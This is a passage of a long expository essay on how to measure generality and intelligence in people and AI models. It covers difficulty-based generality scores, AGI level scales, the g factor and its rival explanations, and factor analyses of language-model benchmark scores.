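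The chess example has a different problem. It concerns how well someone performs at one task rather than how many tasks they can do. Someone who loses every game to Stockfish may still be able to cook, read a map and learn Portuguese. The contrast between walking and chess is better evidence because it suggests that human ability is uneven in a way that reflects our evolutionary history.

The two sides are closer on the facts than their tone suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", and Hassabis grants that finite systems specialise. Much of their remaining disagreement is about which range of tasks the word "general" should refer to. Humans are general, though unevenly, over the range of things humans do, but plainly not over all computable functions.

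Researchers also disagree about whether a single broad system or a collection of specialists will work better in practice. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to win, and cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They argue that a fixed amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This would follow if the tasks had nothing in common, but when tasks share structure, learning one can help with another. They acknowledge this, and also that tasks can interfere with one another when a model learns them together. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks and the model, and can't be determined from the no-free-lunch theorem.

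They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence as a replacement for AGI. A system has it if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to tasks outside the human domain that "have utility". They would measure it by how fast the system learns new tasks. This range of tasks is surprisingly wide for a proposal that recommends specialisation. They leave "utility" undefined and say that their argument doesn't depend on how it is defined, but the definition determines which non-human tasks are in the range, and therefore which systems qualify. They also call rival definitions inconsistent for applying the word "general" to a limited range. That objection is much weaker if generality is always relative to a stated range.

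### Success plotted against difficulty

Once the range of tasks is fixed, one still needs to measure how evenly an agent covers it. If the tasks are divided into domains and the agent's scores compared across them, the result depends on where the boundaries are drawn. In 2021, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed sorting tasks by difficulty instead. Their method can be applied to a single agent, unlike the g factor, which describes a population.

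They illustrate the trouble with measuring generality by domain by imagining two agents that take the same six tests of four questions each. Both average 0.625. The first agent gets something right on every test, whereas the second fails two tests completely, so the first looks more general. Sorting the same questions by difficulty makes the second look more general, because it does consistently well on easy questions and fails as the questions get harder. The first makes mistakes at every level of difficulty because it always gets one kind of question wrong.

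The calculation assigns each task a difficulty h and plots ψ(h), the share of tasks of that difficulty that the agent solves. The area under this curve is the agent's capability, Ψ. An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it has a capability of 5.

The next quantity is M, the integral of h · ψ(h), which is large when many of the agent's successes are on difficult tasks. Dividing M by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the tasks it solves. For an agent with a clean cut-off this average is exactly half its capability, which is as low as it can be for that capability. If the agent misses some easy tasks and makes up for them with harder ones, the average rises. The spread S measures the excess:

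S = √(2M − Ψ²).

Generality is 1/S. An agent with a clean cut-off has a spread of zero and therefore infinite generality, however low the cut-off is.

Suppose difficulties run from 0 to 10. One agent solves half the tasks at every difficulty. Its capability is 0.5 × 10 = 5, and M is 0.5 × 50 = 25, so S = √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is 0.2. Another agent solves every task up to difficulty 4, half of those from 4 to 6, and none above 6. Its capability is also 4 + 1 = 5, but M is 8 + 5 = 13, so S = √(26 − 25) = 1 and its generality is 1. The table adds two extreme cases with the same capability.

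| What the agent solves | Capability | M | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| All up to 4, half from 4 to 6 | 5 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| All up to 5, none beyond | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| None up to 5, all beyond | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

Spread has the same units as difficulty, so changing the difficulty scale from 0–10 to 0–100 would divide every finite generality score by ten. For comparisons between tests, Hernández-Orallo's team uses a normalised version that runs from −1 to +1. An agent that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it scores +1, one that succeeds equally often at every difficulty scores 0, and one that solves only the hardest tasks scores −1.

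The measure is most informative when an agent fails easy tasks, since its ability evidently doesn't extend to some of them, but it doesn't show why the agent fails. The first agent in the table might be perfect in half the domains and hopeless in the rest, or it might know every domain and be careless half the time. It would be a specialist only in the first case, but its score would be the same in both. An agent could also score perfectly while being completely unable to do one kind of task, if all tasks of that kind were above its cut-off.

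### Results for people, animals and machines

The 2021 team applied the measure to several sets of results, including results from 496 people on 23 maze puzzles. Their normalised generality averaged 0.31, and about 13% of them scored below zero, meaning that they did relatively badly on the easier mazes. Capability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03.

Another test compared how well 48 people and 12 computer programs found missing letters in series. Two simple programs that looked for arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed such a pattern but failed on easy series that followed another. The measure is designed to detect this kind of narrow skill, which an average score would not show.

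A third comparison used object recognition. Humans, macaques and six artificial neural networks saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second, then chose which of two clear pictures showed the same object. Humans had the highest capability and the highest generality. Only the humans and macaques always scored above 60% on the easiest pictures. Capability and generality had a correlation of 0.92 here, but the researchers warn that the narrow range of difficulties may have produced it.

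Ten rats had low generality on a task where they had to tell new smells from ones they had already met, among as many as 72 smells. Their success depended surprisingly little on how many smells they had to remember. Their low generality looks more like inconsistency than specialisation, since there was only one kind of task.

The researchers concluded that humans tend to be more general than other animals and than the AI systems of the time. There were exceptions, such as one set of problems in a simulated environment on which the machines were more general than the people. Each comparison covers a single test or a small family of tests, so a high score for letter series is evidence of generality over letter series only. Comparing agents in general would require a much wider set of tasks, all on one scale of difficulty.

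### Who decides what is difficult

Finding that difficulty scale is the main problem with the approach. The agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond has infinite generality. If we reverse the order of difficulty, the same agent solves only the hard tasks, and its generality falls to 0.14.

People and machines find different things hard. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator, while recognising a half-hidden cup is easy for a person and was for decades hard for a machine. If human error rates set the difficulty scale, a machine may therefore seem to fail at easy tasks and succeed at hard ones. In an earlier experiment, ChatGPT 3.5 did equally well on school mathematics problems whether people found them easy or hard, which gives a flat curve on a human scale and a normalised generality of about zero. On a scale built from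 the errors of other language models, the same answers might show success falling fairly steadily as difficulty rises.

The 2021 paper prefers difficulties that come from the task itself, such as the amount of distortion in a picture or the computing effort needed to find a pattern. This avoids relying on a particular population, but someone still has to choose the measure. The paper compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers, using two such measures. One counted how many of the most similar flowers belonged to another species, and the other counted how many questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower. The most general program differed between the two measures, and so did the most capable one. Anyone who reports a generality score should therefore say how they measured difficulty, and ideally show that the ranking holds under another reasonable measure.

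### Levels instead of a number

Most published scales avoid the problem by describing generality in words. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the source of the "emerging AGI" category, uses only two degrees of generality. A system is narrow if it is for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper rates performance separately, by comparison with adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of those adults, "expert" the 90th and "exceptional" the 99th, while "superhuman" means better than everyone. Stockfish counts as superhuman and narrow.

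Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the level it reaches on most tasks, so a few brilliant results don't raise its rating. They acknowledge that they haven't decided which tasks make up the range, what proportion a system has to pass, or whether some tasks should be compulsory. They expect the proportion to be very high but below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. They also want testers to keep adding tasks, because no list could include everything a sufficiently general system can do.

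Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer a finer scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). It runs from G.0, for a system that can't do any task, to G.5, for one that can do every human cognitive task. The Go program AlphaGo is at G.1 because it has mastered one game. Waymo's self-driving car is at G.2 because it has mastered a set of closely related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are at G.3, for systems that can do tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities. G.4 requires success in most human cognitive domains.

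More levels help, but G.3 still covers agents that handle anything from a few domains to just under half of them. The first two levels above zero require mastery, while G.3 and G.4 only require the agent to "operate successfully". A mediocre system can therefore outrank an excellent but narrower one. This is reasonable for a measure of generality, as long as nobody reads the level as a grade for overall ability. Morris and colleagues guard against that reading by reporting performance alongside generality.

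These scales also measure something different from the 2021 formula. The first two agents in the table each solve half of the tasks, so they would get the same score on a count of tasks passed, but under the formula one is five times as general as the other. The count is more useful for estimating how much of a job an agent could take over, while the formula is more useful for predicting which tasks the agent will fail, if the scale of difficulty is a good one.

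### Replacing intelligence with generality

*On the Measure of a Model* proposes evaluating AI models for generality instead of intelligence. It bases this partly on evidence that the language models that do well on abstract puzzles meant to test intelligence are not reliably the ones that people prefer or that do best at practical tasks. The paper also argues that one can pursue breadth without assuming that a single hidden capacity produces it, just as an engineer can build a robot that plays handball, badminton and polo without believing in "athletic intelligence".

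That last argument is sound, but the paper gives two definitions of generality that don't agree. The first is average performance over a distribution of tasks. By that definition the first two agents in the table are equally general, if every difficulty counts equally, and the choice of distribution raises the same problem of weights as Legg and Hutter's measure. Later the paper says that an average isn't enough and defines generality as 1/S, which it credits to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. However, its formula for S is a different one. It measures how far the agent's successes are scattered around their own average difficulty:

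S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh,

where h̄ is that average. This penalises agents for being capable. On the 0–10 scale, an agent that solves every single task has a spread of 9.13 and a generality of 0.11. The agent that solves half the tasks at each difficulty has a generality of 0.15, and so counts as more general than one that never fails. Anyone who wants to follow the paper's advice should use the 2021 formula.

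The paper also claims that if a model is tested on n tasks with m questions each, the uncertainty about its average performance over all tasks shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm). If that were true, a long enough test of arithmetic alone would show how well the model does at everything. But an earlier step in the paper's proof contains a term that shrinks only as the number of tasks grows, and this is the term that matters for generality. After a few hundred arithmetic questions, another thousand would add almost no information about how well the model translates or plans, so it is more useful to test new kinds of task.

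## Interpreting correlations between test scores

How one agent's successes are spread over easy and hard tasks is evidence about that agent alone. Psychologists have mostly looked instead at groups, giving many people the same set of tests and checking whether those who do well on one tend to do well on the others.

People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), reported this for children at a village school. Three people graded the children's intelligence, and Spearman tested how finely the children could distinguish pitches, brightnesses and weights. All nine correlations between a grade and a sense were positive, averaging 0.38 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. At a preparatory school for boys, results in classics, French, English and mathematics correlated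 positively with one another, and also with musical talent and the ability to distinguish pitches. When scores on all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, psychologists call the pattern the positive manifold. They have since found it in so many populations that it is among the best-established results in their field.

Spearman drew a stronger conclusion, that whatever the intelligence grades had in common was the same thing that the senses had in common. Random measurement errors usually pull correlations towards zero, so he estimated what the correlations would have been without such errors. This raised the village children's correlation from 0.38 to about 1. His conclusion was too confident, because the correction relied on a few modest correlations from small groups, and one corrected value was 1.04, which is higher than any real correlation can be. His final wording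 was more careful, attributing the correlations between dissimilar tests to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Psychologists still disagree about whether it is one function or a group.

### Extracting a factor

Three of the preparatory school's correlations are enough to show the method. French and mathematics correlated at 0.67, French and music at 0.57, and mathematics and music at 0.51. Suppose that a single hidden variable accounts for all three. A test's loading is its correlation with this variable, and the correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. Solving the three equations gives

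French loading = √(0.67 × 0.57 / 0.51) = 0.87,

and loadings of 0.77 for mathematics and 0.66 for music. The square of a loading is the share of that test's variance, meaning the spread of its scores, that the hidden variable explains. The three squares average 0.59, so the factor explains 59% of the variance.

Three loadings can usually be made to fit three correlations, so testing the idea of a single factor requires a fourth subject. If English has a loading of 0.79, it should correlate with French, mathematics and music at 0.68, 0.61 and 0.52. The actual correlations were 0.67, 0.64 and 0.51, which is a good fit.

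With larger sets of tests, researchers often use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. If there are K tests and every pair correlates at r, the first component explains a share of

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

When K tests are completely uncorrelated, the first principal component still explains 1/K of the variance in scores, so four unrelated tests give 25%. In people, the first component, known as the g factor, typically explains 40–60% of the variance (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

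### A description of a population

A person's g score is a position relative to other people who took the same tests. It doesn't show how many kinds of task the person can do.

A large g factor among a group of agents is not evidence that any of them is general. Suppose a hundred chess programs of widely varying strength take tests of openings, tactics and endgames. The strong programs do well on all three and the weak ones do badly, so a single factor might explain nearly all the variance, even though the programs can only play chess. By contrast, a hundred copies of one agent with extremely broad abilities would show no factor, because their scores would differ only by chance.

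Many psychologists nevertheless treat g as something inside each person. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes this theory, in which g is a general ability that improves a person's performance across different tasks. The theory may be true, but the correlations alone don't establish it, because several other mechanisms would also produce them.

### How correlations arise without a general ability

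The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed one such mechanism in 1916. Imagine a mind with 100 elements, each of which may be strong or weak in a given person independently of the others. A test score is the sum of the 50 elements that the test happens to use. If each test draws its 50 at random, two tests share 25 on average. Only the shared elements make the two scores rise and fall together, so the correlation is about

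25 / √(50 × 50) = 0.5.

The first component of ten such tests would explain about 55% of the variance, which is well within the usual range for people. But nothing in this mind is a general ability, because each element contributes to about half of the tests and probably none contributes to all ten.

Process overlap theory, a newer version of Thomson's theory by Kovacs and Conway, replaces his abstract, interchangeable elements with processes that cognitive psychologists study. Some of these processes are for one kind of material, such as words or shapes, while others, such as the control of attention, are useful in many domains. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that tests draw on the domain-general processes more often, so these cause most of the overlap between tests. But *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* stresses that no single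 process is necessary for every item on every test. Attention control is still a general ability in the loose sense that it serves an agent in many domains, but according to the theory, no single ability causes all the correlations.

In the mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues introduced in 2006, abilities become correlated because they help one another grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn to reason, for example, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, give the equation

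dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ,

where xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own. The sum runs over the other abilities j, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

Suppose two abilities raise each other with a strength, M, of 0.2, and each has a limit, the level it would reach without the other's help. Someone whose limits are 10 and 10 ends up at 12.5 on both. Someone whose limits are 12 and 10 ends up at 14.6 and 12.9, so a higher limit on the first ability raises the second too. In a population where the two limits are unrelated and vary equally, the final levels correlate at 2M/(1 + M²), or about 0.38. In this model g summarises abilities without causing them, as a stock market index summarises prices. If g is a cause, it is a shared influence that makes the abilities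 correlate.

Some direct evidence supports mutualism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model described these changes better than a model with a single g factor. But the study covers only two abilities over a short period late in development.

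### The case for g as a cause

Thomson's argument and the mutualism model prove that a positive manifold can arise without a single cause, but it may still have one in people. Defenders of a causal g point out that independently constructed sets of tests yield g factors that correlate above 0.95, as Krakauer reports. Scores on g are also partly heritable, correlate with brain size, and predict success at school and work. A single cause is a simple explanation for all these findings.

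The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck also objected to sampling models. They argued that some very narrow tests load highly on g, although they should draw on few elements. Some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, which look closely related, often correlate only modestly. Brain damage can also impair one ability and spare the others, which is surprising if all abilities share most of their elements. Van der Maas and colleagues question how robust these findings are. Gilles Gignac criticized mutualism, arguing that it implies weaker correlations in young children, before the abilities have had time to help one another, whereas the g factor seems stable from the age of three. Van der Maas and Kan have disputed his premises.

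The 0.95 correlation is weaker evidence for a causal g than it looks. In the mind Thomson imagined, total scores on two separate sets of twenty tests would also correlate at about 0.95, because each set covers nearly all the elements. Heritability doesn't establish a causal g either, since a hundred independent elements could each be heritable.

The main weakness of the causal theory is that, after a century of research, psychologists still don't agree on what g is. Candidates include mental energy, brain size, working memory and how fast the brain processes information. An intervention that changed scores on all tests in proportion to their loadings on g would be strong evidence for a single cause. Training one skill can't settle the question, because we would expect the student DD's gains from practising digits to stay narrow whether or not DD also had a general ability that practice left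 unchanged.

Van der Maas and colleagues think all three mechanisms may contribute, which seems the most reasonable view at present. The positive manifold is good evidence that a person who excels in one domain is probably above average in others, but it is weak evidence for any particular explanation of why.

### Predicting performance in a job

An employer can use a general test without knowing what causes g, as long as its scores predict job performance. In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reviewed 85 years of research on hiring and estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51 for jobs of medium complexity. In 2022 Paul Sackett and three colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31. This reduced the estimated share of the variance in performance that ability accounts for from 26% to about 10%.

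Most of the change comes from one statistical correction. Employers only learn how well someone performs if they hire them. If they hire partly by test score, many low scorers are missing from the data, and the correlation between test scores and performance is lower among employees than it would be among all applicants. If employees' scores are spread two-thirds as widely as applicants' scores, an observed correlation of 0.25 implies a correlation of about 0.36 among applicants.

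Schmidt and Hunter had applied a large correction of this kind. Sackett's team objected that most of the underlying studies tested existing employees who had been hired without using the test. Scores in such a group may vary almost as much as among applicants, so a correction calculated from other kinds of study makes the estimate too high.

In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that current employees are a selected group too. Employers may have chosen them by education or interviews, both of which are related to ability, and some of the weakest have probably left. If so, omitting the correction makes the estimate too low. Sackett and his colleagues answer that indirect selection usually narrows the range only a little, and that when nobody has measured the narrowing, it is better to leave the estimate uncorrected than to guess. A later analysis by Sackett and others, using only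 studies from this century, gave an even lower estimate of about 0.22. The 0.51 was probably too high, but nobody has the data to say exactly how much.

The revision also changed how general tests compare with specific ones. Schmidt and Hunter had estimated the correlation between job knowledge tests and job performance at 0.48, slightly below their estimate for general ability tests. Sackett's team estimated it at 0.40, clearly above their own estimate for general ability tests. Evidence of domain competence seems to be a better guide than a general test when applicants already know the work. However, job knowledge tests are useless for choosing trainees, and a general test may still be the best available for them.

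### Factor analyses of AI models

AI researchers have applied the same methods to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance, according to Krakauer. They called it general achievement because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little evidence of ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Those models are now old, but the wording still matters because a common factor doesn't show whether models differ in how well they learn or in how much they have already learned.

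Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. They take this as evidence for a general capability, but they also criticize the benchmarks because many seem to measure the same thing. They then gave ten models three tests from neuropsychology. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. One part of that score, from a multiple-choice test in which the model completes a pattern of pictures, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. Ten models is a small sample, but the result suggests that different benchmarks could have produced a much weaker general factor.

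*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) makes the same criticism of such analyses in general, saying that the factors depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks researchers include. For instance, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in language models' scores in 2023, whereas Ilić and Gignac found one.

Krakauer asks whether the general factor is getting weaker. The table follows four benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

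| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all built larger models and trained them on more text, so models improved at everything together. Later, some specialised in programming or in models that reason at length before answering.

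The 64% figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. For a single correlation of 0.43 among four models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 0.98. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. When all the models are pooled, the first component stays above 90% throughout. A comparison on five benchmarks is more informative because it has seven models in each of the two middle periods. Between those periods, the first component fell from 92% to 77%.

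Even that fall in the correlations might not be due to specialisation. By 2024 the leading models were close to full marks on some of these benchmarks, so their scores could differ only slightly. This narrow range would shrink the correlations, as it does among employees whom an employer has already selected.

Krakauer also removes the first component from the five-benchmark scores and finds that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But removing the component creates negative correlations by itself. The component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so a model's five remainders have to add up to about zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation has to be −0.25, so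 the observed average is not evidence of a trade-off. The pairs that stay positive may still be informative. For example, competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlate at 0.59 after the removal.

### Problems specific to AI models

Psychologists can treat people as separate members of a natural population. Krakauer gives several reasons why this doesn't work for AI models. One is that developers train them on overlapping collections of internet text. Two benchmarks may correlate because models that have absorbed more of the same text score higher on both, even if the benchmarks require quite different skills. This resembles Thomson's shared elements.

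Test scores can also correlate because later models tend to be better at everything. If a sample includes models from 2019 and from 2025, the new ones will score higher than the old ones on almost any two benchmarks. Krakauer corrected for this by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. On five benchmarks, the first component then explained 77% of the variance instead of 90%, so most of the general factor remained.

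Differences in model size also raise the correlations between test scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) compared models on 19 kinds of reasoning task. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. One factor, which was partly a proxy for size, made up 72% of the variance that the factors jointly explained.

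These corrections can also remove too much. If making a model larger gives it a general ability, controlling for size removes some of that ability from the analysis. The number of large factors also depends on how one assumes scores relate to ability. Kearns's dominant factor splits into two of similar size (41% and 37%) if one assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, instead of a straight line. Adding a term for size barely changes that split.

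The remaining problem is that developers know the benchmarks and work to improve their scores. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves performance at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work to improve each one, and the correlations reflect the developers' budgets and priorities.

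Epoch's data slightly favour the contingent world. The first component captures about half of the variance. A second, much weaker one separates models good at operating software from models good at vision and mathematics. Most of Anthropic's Claude models are at the software end, and several OpenAI models are at the other. This matches Anthropic's known priorities, and its extra work on software evidently didn't make its models equally outstanding at mathematics. The second component is only borderline significant, though, so this is weak evidence. As a better test, Epoch suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for correlate with scores on the rest. It's hard to know which benchmarks qualify, because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data.

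### What the Epoch Capabilities Index assumes

Epoch also combines 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A plain average wouldn't do, because most models have taken only some of the benchmarks. An average also treats all questions as equally difficult, as Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, points out. Epoch instead uses a formula similar to those behind many school and intelligence tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give it as

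score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 2, a model one unit more capable scores 88% and a model one unit less capable scores 12%.

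A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. In the original paper, these were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models. If one has taken only an easy benchmark and the other only a hard one, a third model's scores on both show how much harder the second benchmark is. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

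The most important assumption is that one number describes each model. If all the slopes are positive, a model with a higher C has a higher predicted score on every benchmark. The formula therefore can't represent one model being better at programming while another is better at interpreting images. Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't really capture a model's capabilities, and that they chose it for simplicity. The formula still works fairly well, explaining 71% of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. But its errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that involves images, where Google's Gemini models did better.

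The index thus measures capability on the mix of tasks that benchmark designers have chosen to test. A good fit doesn't prove that a single ability produces the scores, because the formula would fit about equally well in the deep world and the contingent one. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its domain, and that developers who optimise for the benchmarks can make their models look more capable than they are. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general index of 160, so someone choosing a model for mathematical work should use the mathematics index.

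## Testing whether an agent can learn new skills

Test scores, however they are combined, don't show how an agent acquired its skill. A developer may have produced that skill by supplying large amounts of data. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes a program that stores an enormous number of situations from a video game, each with a good action, and responds to a new situation by looking up the most similar one. The program barely generalises, but with enough data it could reach almost any score. Chollet concludes that no skill demonstrates intelligence by itself, unless it is skill at learning across a broad range of tasks.

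People usually take another person's skill as a sign of general intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so Chollet considers it safe to assume that someone who plays it well used a general ability to learn it. That may be why chess once seemed a good test of intelligence in machines. But a person can also become good at chess by practising longer than others.

### Fluid and crystallised ability

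In the 1940s the psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid ability from crystallised ability. Fluid ability is the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems, such as working out how a strange pattern of shapes continues. Crystallised ability is the knowledge and skill a person has already acquired, such as vocabulary. In Cattell's theory, people build crystallised ability by applying fluid ability to what they study, so scores on the two correlate.

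Fluid ability tends to decline from early adulthood, while vocabulary usually keeps growing for decades. A person may therefore know more at 60 than at 25 but learn more slowly.

### How narrow human expertise is

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions for five seconds to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, who then tried to reconstruct them from memory. With positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, all three placed only a few correctly, and the master did no better than the beginner.

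Three players are far too few to measure the size of the effect. Fernand Gobet and Simon later pooled several studies and found that masters keep a small advantage even on random positions, probably because familiar groups of pieces appear in them by chance. But the main finding has held up. Masters remember positions well because they have learned thousands of chess patterns, so their memory is about as specialised as the student DD's memory for digits.

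Learning chess might still improve other abilities. Psychologists call this far transfer when the other abilities have little in common with the trained one. In 2016, Giovanni Sala and Gobet combined 24 studies of chess lessons for schoolchildren. Children who took the lessons gained more than other children on tests of mathematics, reading and cognition, by an average of 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move a typical child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. But hardly any of the studies gave the comparison group a different new activity, so novelty or extra attention might explain the gain. The same year, John Jerrim and colleagues reported a randomised trial in 100 English primary schools that found no effect on mathematics a year after the lessons ended.

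Sala and Gobet found much the same for music and memory training. Across 38 studies of music lessons, the average gain was 0.16 standard deviations, and it was smaller in the better-designed studies. Children who trained their working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, improved by 0.46 standard deviations on tasks that resembled the training but by only 0.12 on other tasks.

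These reviews are good evidence that practice in one domain rarely raises general ability, but they don't show that general ability is irrelevant to learning chess. Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found in 2016 that chess skill correlates with fluid reasoning at about 0.24. A strong player is somewhat more likely than a weak one to reason well about new problems, but fluid reasoning accounts for only about 6% of the variance in chess skill. Watching a player learn something unfamiliar would be much better evidence of general ability than their skill at chess.

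### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet makes this kind of learning the definition of intelligence. An agent is intelligent to the extent that it turns built-in knowledge and experience into new skills efficiently. Leaving out some averaging, each task contributes

ω · θ · GD / (P + E),

and the agent's intelligence is the average contribution over a stated range of tasks.

Here θ is the skill reached, a score that counts as good enough at the task. The weight ω is how much the evaluator values that score. An agent that reaches it only half the time gets roughly half the credit.

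The other three terms compare the lengths of computer programs, as Legg and Hutter's K does. P and E both refer to the shortest program that would play a new game well enough. P is the share of this program that the agent's built-in knowledge supplies. E is the relevant new information the agent receives during training, divided by the program's length.

GD, the difficulty of generalisation, is the share of the program that would still be missing given both the agent's built-in knowledge and the simplest program that does perfectly in training. In Chollet's example, points on a line are labelled "true" or "false", with −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". One of the simplest rules that fits is "true above zero". If −0.1 turns out to be "true", that rule fails, and the agent needed to be ready for more than the examples required. When the simplest rule keeps working, GD is zero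 and the task contributes nothing, however high the agent scores.

Now suppose two agents reach the same score in a new game, a fast learner after 10 rounds and a slow learner after 10 million. The shortest adequate program is 1,000 bits long, and each agent starts with 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2. Let GD also be 0.2 and let ω · θ be 1. If each round offers the fast learner 60 bits of useful new information, its E is 0.6. If each round offers the slow learner an average of 0.01 bits, the total is 100,000 bits and its E is 100.

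| | Rounds | P | E | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 |
| Slow learner | 10 million | 0.2 | 100 | 0.2 / 100.2 = 0.002 |

The slow learner needed a million times as many rounds but scores only about 125 times lower. Chollet counts only information that the agent has not yet absorbed, so rounds that repeat what it already knows don't lower its score. The gap would probably be wider in practice, because ten million rounds cover so much of the game that the simplest program that succeeds in training may well succeed afterwards too. GD for the slow learner would then be close to zero. A third agent, whose designer had built in the whole solution, would need no practice and would score zero for the same reason.

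The range of tasks matters because no agent learns everything efficiently. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. Chollet therefore wants to compare AI systems with people on tasks that people care about, and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to cover all environments.

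As with K, nobody can calculate these quantities exactly. Chollet's practical advice is to compare agents that have similar built-in knowledge and can learn the same tasks, set a score that all of them can reach, and see which needs the least experience to reach it. Deciding what counts as knowledge is harder. Chollet says that an agent's built-in learning strategies are part of its intelligence and shouldn't count against it, but admits that the line between a learning strategy and knowledge is partly subjective. A sense of direction, for example, could be either. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises the broader objection that the everyday idea of intelligence probably includes more than efficient learning, although efficient learning is clearly a sign of it. That seems right, and Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one.

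### The ARC-AGI tests

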